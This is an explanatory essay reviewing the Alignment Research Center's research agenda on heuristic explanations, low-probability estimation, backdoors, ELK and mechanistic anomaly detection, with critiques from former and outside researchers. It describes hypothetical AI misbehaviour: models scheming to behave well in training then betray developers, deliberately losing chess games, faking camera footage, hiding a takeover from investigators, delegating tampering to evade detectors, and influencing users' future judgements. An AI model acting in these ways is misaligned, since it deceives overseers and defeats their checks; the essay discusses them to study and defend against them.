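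But ARC's version needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be an exact copy. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons with those in its version. Its descriptions of the neurons are also approximate, and it hasn't worked out how the errors add up. ARC therefore knows a good deal about the network but can't use this knowledge to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. ARC says that matching sampling here would be "a major research breakthrough", and has set it as a public challenge.

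Two readers tried the challenge and posted their methods in the discussion under *AlgZoo*. One found that three of ARC's five neurons, and neuron 8, closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in their activity, though only about 95% in some subsets. The reader had not examined the other ten neurons.

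The other reader, Martin Keane, found that switching off almost any neuron badly hurts the network's accuracy. When he set every number except the two largest to zero, the network was always right, so its mistakes must come from interference by the other numbers. He also found that the combined activity of the neurons follows a spiral over time, and the network reads a position from that spiral. A smaller adjustment indicates whether the largest or second-largest number came first.

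ARC replied by asking whether he could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He was still working on it. Both readers learned something real about the network, largely by running it and looking for patterns. Many interpretability researchers would be pleased with such results, but ARC wants explanations that don't assume the patterns will continue.

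Christiano's remark that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks sounds more pessimistic than *AlgZoo*. There, ARC claims to understand two of them, but people had to spot the useful features by hand. ARC calls these analyses mainly a warm-up. It wants an algorithm that finds explanations by itself and keeps working as networks grow, and analyzing 32 parameters by hand doesn't provide one.

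The little evidence ARC has about its second bet isn't encouraging. Several researchers have put substantial effort into explaining a network with 432 parameters, which takes very little computing to train, and they haven't finished. Christiano can fairly reply that the bet is about automated search, which ARC hasn't built yet. But he could say the same about almost any failure by people, so the bet won't be tested until ARC has an algorithm to try.

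### Training a single layer

ARC has also approached trained networks by extending its methods for random networks to ones with a little training. It chose a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and only the second layer, which combines the hidden neurons into a single output, has been trained. As Neyman explained in his 2025 progress report for ARC, the estimator has to work for every possible second layer, but only on average over the random first layers.

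Cumulant propagation is unlikely to work on trained networks, because it assumes that the higher-order statistics it leaves out matter less and less, and training can produce a network for which this is false.

Suppose a network outputs 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The mean is 0.1, the variance is 0.99, the third cumulant is 9.7 and the fourth is about 93. Each statistic is roughly ten times larger than the one before, so there's no obvious point after which the rest can be ignored. An estimator that used only the mean and variance would treat the output as a bell curve, and would put the chance of a value as high as 10 at less than one in a billion billion, when it is actually 1%.

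ARC instead approximates the value the network computes just before its final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs. With a single, normally distributed input x, the polynomial might be

f(x) = a + bx + c(x² − 1).

The mean of f is a, the variance is b² + 2c², and the third cumulant is 6b²c + 8c³. Anyone who knows a, b and c can calculate these without running the network. With many inputs, the coefficients fill large multidimensional tables, and each cumulant becomes an infinite sum of products of their entries.

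ARC then has to find the tables and compute the sum. It solves the first problem by putting the tables in the explanation, which has enough room for them as long as the number of samples to compete with is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. ARC also believes an algorithm could learn the tables while the network trains.

The second problem is harder. If the hidden layer is far larger than the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise, it has to detect which terms are too small to matter. ARC was still working on this in 2025 and doesn't appear to have published a full solution since.

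This is more relevant to the second bet than ARC's results on random networks, because the explanation isn't empty and an algorithm might find it during training. But Neyman calls the setting "fairly narrow" and expects the algorithm to be so complex that it might be slower than sampling in practice. ARC would still have to extend it to deeper networks, narrower hidden layers and networks whose layers have all been trained.

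The gap between this work and *AlgZoo* is larger than the sizes of the networks suggest. The networks trained to find the second-largest number are RNNs, which use the same weights at every step. Neyman expects even random RNNs to be much harder than the random networks ARC can already handle, because reusing weights makes complicated structure more likely to arise by chance.

### Scrambled networks

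One commenter under *Returning to ARC* thought the agenda sounded like a bet on P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe this is false. The reply was that ARC might well fail, but that its plan isn't really related to P = NP. ARC needs to explain a network only if it can watch that network being trained.

ARC has a good reason not to attempt the harder task, because a scrambled program can hide how it works from anyone who has only the finished code. Winer calls this kind of scrambling indistinguishability obfuscation in his overview for ARC.

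Somebody could write a program that behaves well unless its input contains a secret 128-bit password. If they scrambled the code well enough, an inspector couldn't find the password by reading it. Trying inputs wouldn't work either, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible passwords. A neural network can carry out the same calculations as a program, so somebody could in principle build the scrambled version into a network's weights, and then no analysis of the finished network would be enough to find the password.

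A hidden trigger of this kind is called a backdoor. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied a formal notion of backdoors in its 2024 paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. ARC worries about a similar problem in advanced AI. A model that behaves well until it sees a sign that it could take over also has a hidden trigger, even if nobody put it there deliberately.

Under its worst-case method, ARC can't assume that ordinary training won't scramble a network as thoroughly as a cryptographer would. There is no obvious reason why training would do this, and someone who prefers to study real models could reasonably wait for evidence that it happens. But the 432-parameter network is already hard to untangle, even though nobody scrambled it.

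The person who scrambled the program with the password could still explain it, because they had the original code. ARC hopes to get the same advantage by recording a network's structure during training. Winer says ARC believes this kind of monitoring is necessary for its methods to withstand a model that works against them.

In its post on random networks, the Alignment Research Center describes how such a record might work. The estimator would receive advice about which unusual statistics to track, and another algorithm would update the advice each time gradient descent changed the weights. For the network that outputs 10 on 1% of inputs, the advice would have to identify the rare value, which the mean and variance don't capture.

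ARC hasn't yet found the algorithm for these updates, and it doubts that its idea of using a compressed description of the weights as advice works as stated. If a network began by scrambling its own weights, a short description of the original weights might not help, and the estimator might need a short description of the scrambled weights instead.

Watching training could also be difficult in practice. Matolcsi pointed out that AI companies may keep building new products on a model they trained years earlier. ARC would then have missed the start of training and might have to ask the company to train another model from scratch. He thought ARC accepted that this could be fatal to its plans.

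He also found it daunting that so much of training consists of learning to predict the next word, before developers teach the model the tasks they care about. The explanation would have to cover that early training well enough that researchers could later convert it easily into an explanation of, say, why the model protects a diamond.

### What the explanation should leave out

Matolcsi's main objection is that ARC had no way to make an algorithm explain the right things. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that outsiders usually asked within minutes questions such as what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and what kind of object such an argument would be. He couldn't answer. He became sceptical enough to leave, and puts the chance that the ambitious version of the agenda succeeds at about 0%. ARC nevertheless recommends his essays to readers who want to understand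 the objections to its work.

His objection starts from the fact that some of what a network does can't be explained from the network alone. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people often write the two words together. The full reason involves an election and the history that led to it, which an explanation of GPT-2 can't include, so researchers have to take the pattern as a given fact about the training data. But if they could also take it as given that the model behaves nicely whenever somebody asks it to, the explanation would be useless for finding a model that only pretends to be nice.

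When Matolcsi was at ARC, the organization didn't plan to draw a sharp line between these cases. It hoped to design a score for explanations and an algorithm that would improve the score within a fixed computing budget. The algorithm would explain the easiest and most important things first, and ARC hoped it would explain everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

Matolcsi doubts that anyone can design such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But if the score rewarded such derivations, the algorithm might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model hasn't learned, and never explain the model's plans. There could be countless distractions like this,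 and explaining them all might take far more computation than training did.

ARC considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector. It would treat the model and the detector as one network and ask why the detector almost never gives a warning. In principle, the search for an explanation could then ignore any part of the model that doesn't affect the detector's output. But Matolcsi knew of no plan for tracing the detector's signal back to the relevant parts of the model, and thought the detector brought ARC hardly any closer to a solution.

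One reply to his essay compared the problem with ordinary training, where gradient descent determines well enough which facts a language model memorises and which it derives from a general rule, without anyone specifying them. A good score for explanations might similarly determine which facts an explanation treats as basic and which it derives. If the model treats the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" as basic, the explanation would too, but if a model deceives people on purpose, the explanation would have to include its reasons for doing so.

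Matolcsi wasn't convinced. Gradient descent learns whatever improves the model's performance, but the explanation has to cover scheming even when scheming doesn't affect performance, and ignore all the other details that don't affect it. He couldn't see what would lead a search to include scheming and leave out those details.

A member of ARC replied in 2025 that he had raised real problems, but that ARC should first learn to explain networks in purely mathematical settings. After some discussion, the member conceded that no realistic use of ARC's methods could avoid the question of facts learned from data, but still thought it would be easier to answer that question once ARC knew what an explanation looked like.

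The boldest answer came in the 2026 comment by the researcher who had returned to ARC. According to this comment, ARC no longer thinks it needs to divide a limited explanation between important and unimportant behaviour. It used to imagine giving the estimator a separate argument for each quantity it had to estimate. Now it imagines a family of estimators,

Gₘ(X | π),

where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computing available. A model with a trillion parameters would have one explanation of about the same size, which would serve for any typical question about the model. A very specific question might need a little extra advice, roughly as long as the question itself.

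The explanation would describe all the structure the model had learned. The estimator would handle the endless unstructured details when a question required them, and more precisely as m increased. If training had taught the model to scheme, the scheming would be part of the learned structure, so the explanation would have to include it even if nobody had thought to ask about it.

This answers the objection about scheming, but it requires much more of the explanation. The comment acknowledges that the change makes ARC's agenda look "a lot more ambitious" and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC now has to explain the whole of a trillion-parameter model, rather than find its dangerous part, using about as much compute as it took to train the model.

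ARC would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to learn from data. The commenter proposed preferring simple facts. A model needs only a tiny share of its parameters to store the link between "Barack" and "Obama". The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is far more complicated, because stating it precisely would require describing the model. A method that preferred simple facts therefore wouldn't accept that claim as a basic fact about the data. The commenter thought ARC could make something like this work but said it wasn't the main focus. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly.

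In 2025, ARC might have attributed a failure on problems like those in *AlgZoo* to facts that an explanation was allowed to assume, but its new position rules out that excuse.

Matolcsi had also said he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if ARC found one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and would then have some hope that it could work on more realistic models. ARC would need at least one good example before it could look for such a method, and by Winer's account it still didn't have one in 2026.

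## Whether accurate estimates would make AI systems safe

Even if ARC could accurately estimate how a large trained network behaves, developers would still have to define harm in a way that a clever model couldn't get around by faking the evidence.

### What an explanation of a chess AI would provide

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, the reader who had asked about a chess-playing AI wanted to know how an explanation would reveal that the AI sometimes decided not to play well. Christiano replied that the word "trying" would never appear in the output, but that the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where the AI wasn't trying, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to wins.

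For example, an AI might win 90% of its games but lose on purpose whenever its opponent opens by moving a knight to the edge of the board, which happens in one game in a thousand. Its estimated win rate across all games would be about 89.9%, which looks normal, but for games with that opening it would be close to zero. Christiano also expects a good explanation to help people find such openings by identifying what the AI's success depends on. He expects it to help them find changes to the AI that would make it lose on purpose less often, too.

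He applies the same reasoning to a takeover. A developer could estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate would spike when the model started trying to take over, without anyone having to carry out the investigation.

But a model might take over in a way that no investigation would reveal, perhaps by deceiving the investigators. Even a perfect estimator would then give a low number, because nothing would look wrong to the developer. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what people want from alignment, though the approach would be "far from bulletproof". He says ARC has to refer at some point to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations.

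### What became of ELK

This is the ELK problem from 2021, and ARC has dropped most of the approaches it considered then. The main one it kept was to examine why a predictor's outputs are consistent with one another. In late 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* reported that over the past year the researchers had moved almost entirely to this approach. They had developed it into mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output that looks good but was produced differently from the good outputs in training.

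In the vault example, it would work like this:

1. Collect many cases in which the cameras show the diamond and nobody has tampered with them.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor expects to see the diamond in those cases.
3. For each new plan, check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted footage.

If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, the footage doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms didn't stay in place. It would fail even if the fake were a perfect copy, because it relies on atoms staying put when small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the thief made a huge disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement.

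ARC wanted to detect when a model handles an input strangely, even if the input looks normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. In one of its examples, a model has a hidden goal of maximising paperclips. It predicts videos honestly during training in order to survive, then gives false predictions after release to help a robot rebellion. ARC hoped a detector could flag that the model's outputs now depended on its strategy instead of its beliefs.

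### A test that is too suspicious

ARC also proposed a way to carry out the third step. In the simplest version, there are several separate reasons why the diamond might appear, and each accounts for a known share of the training cases. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they have prepared the data carefully enough to be sure that the bad ones together account for at most a small share, ε. They consider every set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases. If any of these sets fails to explain a new case, they treat that case as suspicious.

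The table applies this test with ε = 0.5% to two invented sets of training data.

| Why the diamond appears | Share in data with many robberies | Result | Share in data with almost none | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Accepted | 99.8% | Accepted |
| The AI stops a thief | 9.8% | Accepted | 0.1% | Flagged |
| Someone fakes the footage | 0.2% | Flagged | 0.1% | Flagged |

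The test works as ARC intends when the data contain many robberies, but when they contain almost none, it can't distinguish a successful defence from fake footage, because both are rare enough to leave out. ARC recognised this problem in the same post. The problem matters because a more capable AI is useful partly for its new solutions.

As a remedy, ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops a thief, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe, but when a thief fakes both readings, they agree only because the thief falsified each one separately. The test could therefore look for where the causes of the two readings meet. ARC put this idea on hold until it knew what its explanations would look like.

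### Matolcsi's doubts about anomaly detection

The second essay in Matolcsi's 2025 sequence, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, covers this part of the agenda. He imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the attackers down, and the diamond falls back into place. He finds it hard to believe that a detector could accept this and still reject camera tampering. He expected false alarms even when a thief brought an unfamiliar drill, while his colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause them. Without an algorithm to test, he wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything.

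While he was at ARC, the proposed solution relied on tampering being fragile. If an AI falsifies two cameras and we remove half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. If we remove half of an honest plan, the thief may escape with the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. So if a predictor predicts that the cameras will disagree when some actions are missing, the plan probably involves tampering.

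Matolcsi liked the idea but pointed out that it would also flag an honest AI defending the cameras. If a thief is trying to falsify every camera and we remove half of the AI's defences, the thief will succeed with some cameras and not others. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

An AI could also avoid the test by hiring people to tamper with the cameras or building another AI to do it. Removing part of the plan might then make the whole scheme fail without making the cameras disagree. ARC hoped to remove parts of the explanation instead of the plan, but Matolcsi couldn't see how that would work. For example, an honest defence also depends on gravity staying constant, and he had no idea what the cameras would show if someone deleted that fact from the explanation.

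In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the ARC researcher who updated the plan in 2026 agreed that delegation is a problem. If a model builds another AI, both the model and its developers will be uncertain whether the new AI is aligned. ARC would offer its techniques to AIs doing research, as it does to human researchers, but it doesn't promise that every later system will be aligned.

Matolcsi's objection about scheming is harder to answer. A scheming model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power, and betrays its developers later for the same reason. If the detector's definition of the "usual reason" is this broad, the betrayal looks normal. A narrower definition may cause constant false alarms. In its paperclip example, ARC assumes that a useful definition exists between these, but Matolcsi never understood why there had to be one.

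ARC tried to avoid the question of what counts as an anomaly by assuming that developers had a slow model they could trust. The task was then to detect when a faster, untrusted model would give a different answer, without running the slow one. Matolcsi compared the fast model to a strong chess network and the slow one to a program that searches every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching parts of the network to steps in the search. ARC's newer plan might not need such a match, since it would estimate the network's chance of winning directly.

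### On the back burner

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, another ARC post from late 2022, divides ARC's plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a given behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the definitions and the checking within six months, and thought finding the explanations was the main technical risk.

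More than three years later, Winer reports in his overview for the Alignment Research Center that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. He "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues still think it's possible, but they have mostly set it aside while they try to understand why models perform well in training.

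Working on explanations first makes sense because the anomaly detector would need them. But ARC's 2022 forecast for the checking step was badly wrong, and ARC still only hopes that its main answer to ELK will work. Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan, though he thinks it would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked.

Anomaly detection might be optional, partly because ARC wants its estimator to learn every fact the model learns. Suppose a model discovers a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and people don't know about the danger. The estimator would learn about the danger too, so its estimate of the risk of catastrophe should rise. This deals with harms that people fail to foresee. But if the developers define a catastrophe by what their instruments show, a model that falsifies the instruments can still get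 a low estimate. Without anomaly detection, ARC needs another way to define the harm itself.

### What researchers have detected in existing models

In 2022 ARC encouraged other researchers to test anomaly detection on existing models. It thought these models posed hard anomaly detection problems but not hard cases of ELK. Backdoors are a convenient test because the researchers know which inputs trigger them.

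In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start with a small set of inputs that they trust the model to handle normally. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its losses change on the trusted inputs and on a new one. If the model uses the same mechanism for both, the losses should rise and fall together. If a backdoor produced the new output, the losses should be less closely related.

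On image models, the method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it scored at least 0.98 on a standard measure for every kind of backdoor tested, which means it had at least a 98% chance of ranking a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one. It also worked on models whose backdoors were designed to evade methods that inspect internal activity. The evidence that it works for problems other than backdoors is preliminary.

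This is a good result, but as ARC pointed out in 2022, detecting a trigger when it arrives is much easier than discovering one in advance. Keenan and colleagues also argue that a hidden mechanism has to rely mainly on weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour. This description fits a backdoor better than Matolcsi's schemer, which could use the same planning to behave well and to betray people.

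An earlier study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), was less encouraging. It tested a range of detectors on models trained to make errors under certain conditions. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

Researchers have also continued to work on ELK under that name, though usually on an easier problem. *MechELK* (2026) describes a method for finding knowledge inside a language model that its answers don't reflect. The method locates features that seem to carry the knowledge, intervenes on them to rule out coincidental correlations, and then alters the model's internal activity to bring the knowledge out. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. But the researchers could calculate that figure only because they knew the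 right answers, while ARC's problem concerns cases where people can no longer tell which answers are right.

### Inputs that nobody can describe exactly

Most of ARC's successful estimates are for inputs with an exact mathematical description. The messages people send to a chatbot have no such description, so developers have only examples to work from. Winer proposes using the examples to learn about the distribution of inputs, then working out mechanistically how the network behaves on that distribution.

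His simplest case is a single input that follows a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network fails whenever the input is above 3, which happens about once in 740 inputs. With 1,000 examples, a developer who counts failures will probably see only one or two, so their estimate of the failure rate will typically be off by about 86%. A developer who uses the same examples to estimate the mean, and then calculates the failure rate from the bell curve, will typically be off by about 10%.

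The second developer does better because they know the shape of the curve. If extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve predicts, the calculation could be badly wrong, and 1,000 examples might not reveal the mistake. Winer accepts that ARC will probably need some prior assumptions about the distribution. Safe assumptions are much harder to identify for chatbot messages.

According to the 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC would represent facts about the environment with flexible learned models, much like those in ordinary machine learning. One such fact might be that a calculator gives the right answer when the AI types in an expression. If these models learned everything needed to predict the AI's training loss, they should capture at least everything the AI could have learned about its environment.

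That sounds reasonable, but ARC hasn't tested it. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real data, although it now has specific technical questions where it previously didn't know how to begin. According to the reply to Matolcsi, if ARC fails, it will probably fail on purely computational problems too, so it can leave real data until later. Another commenter asked whether the plan would work for AI systems that keep learning after release. ARC would presumably have to keep updating its explanation as the model changes.

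### Deciding which outcomes are good

ARC also needs a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, by how good they are. Winer calls this "something to align to". The function could be far too slow to run in practice, because ARC would only have to estimate its value.

No short list of rules captures what people value, so the best current plans leave hard questions to somebody's later judgement. An AI could defer to what its user decides in the future, or to its best guess about what an idealised version of the user would decide. Winer favours a fairly modest version, in which the AI keeps the user safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves the questions they can't yet answer to their future self.

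The AI would then have an incentive to influence that future self. It could get a good score by improving the world or by changing the user's mind about the world, much as the vault's AI can protect the diamond or fake the footage. Winer suspects that ARC's tools could train a model towards either kind of goal if they worked at all, but nobody will be able to test this for years. He considers it the most neglected part of the agenda.

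A commenter under *Returning to ARC* doubted that facts about a model could ever settle whether it is aligned, because alignment also depends on the people it serves, what they meant, and what happens as a result. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, we need to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, whether the employee could have asked, and how the decision affected others, and little of this is in the employee's head. Similarly, an explanation could capture every detail of a model's computation without showing which details matter to people.

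The commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system read forbidden data or did something irreversible without permission. That leaves ARC a good deal to do, because developers don't need a complete theory of what managers want in order to train a model not to seize power. The objection is much stronger against the broader claim that ARC could align a model with human intent, since someone outside the model would still have to decide what that intent was.

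Christiano made a related concession when another commenter asked how ARC would preserve the intended meaning of an alignment property. He said that ARC is working first on computations, where the meaning is exact, and will then move on to things people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. It will then turn to hidden structure, such as the presence of a diamond, which it might define as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations. He has some ideas about why this should work, but says they are far from a complete explanation. Even a complete explanation would only cover how to refer to a diamond, and people would still have to decide whether keeping it in the vault was right.

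The same commenter asked why a model wouldn't learn to game the explanation, just as it might game a behavioural test. Christiano replied that ARC's score would also depend on how the model would behave outside training. ARC would still check its method against a hypothetical model that deliberately tries to get a good score. The worst-case method therefore remains part of the plan, though ARC doesn't yet have a finished algorithm to check.

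### Whether ARC should attempt less

Some readers accept that heuristic arguments are useful but object to how much ARC expects of them. In a long comment on ARC's 2024 overview, one reader said that ARC had based a large plan on these arguments without enough evidence that they could support it. He compared this to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, simple grid-based programs that can be interesting without being the foundation of physics. Assumptions about independence can similarly be useful without leading to a general theory of neural networks.

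He wanted a less ambitious programme that worked more closely with the rest of interpretability research. ARC could ask, for example, which independence assumptions would explain the random-looking texture of a cat's fur in an image model, though it had no proposed answer. He thought good mathematics usually comes from studying real systems in this way. Physicists, for example, built a deep theory after noticing that some very different materials behaved alike, whereas trying to develop a theory of every possible magnet might have led nowhere.

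He also argued that a theory can be robust without giving up all assumptions. Some properties of a system survive any small change and disappear only after a change large enough to notice. If trained networks have such properties, researchers could rely on those properties even when a model is under pressure to deceive. ARC's worst-case method can't use them, a drawback ARC has always admitted.

Someone from ARC called the comment probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began, and admitted that their reply didn't fully answer it. They defended the search for mathematical explanations in a broad sense, but conceded that ARC had spent too much effort on the most specific version of the idea. They also pointed out that interpretability had rarely beaten simple baselines on practical tasks, so working more closely with that field wouldn't guarantee better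 results.

ARC has since moved some way towards what the critic wanted, because its comparisons with sampling expose bad assumptions about independence. But its final goal has become more ambitious.

In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher said he thought the best case for the research was that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would be useful for something if people could apply it convincingly to neural networks. On this view, anomaly detection and low-probability estimation are mainly ways to show that the framework has uses, and ARC can revise its plans for them. Matolcsi agreed that such a framework would be exciting in itself. This defence is more modest and easier to believe than the full plan, but it doesn't support Christiano's estimate of how much ARC would reduce the risk of a takeover. To support that estimate, ARC's explanations would have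 to lead to a method developers could use to make a dangerous model safe.
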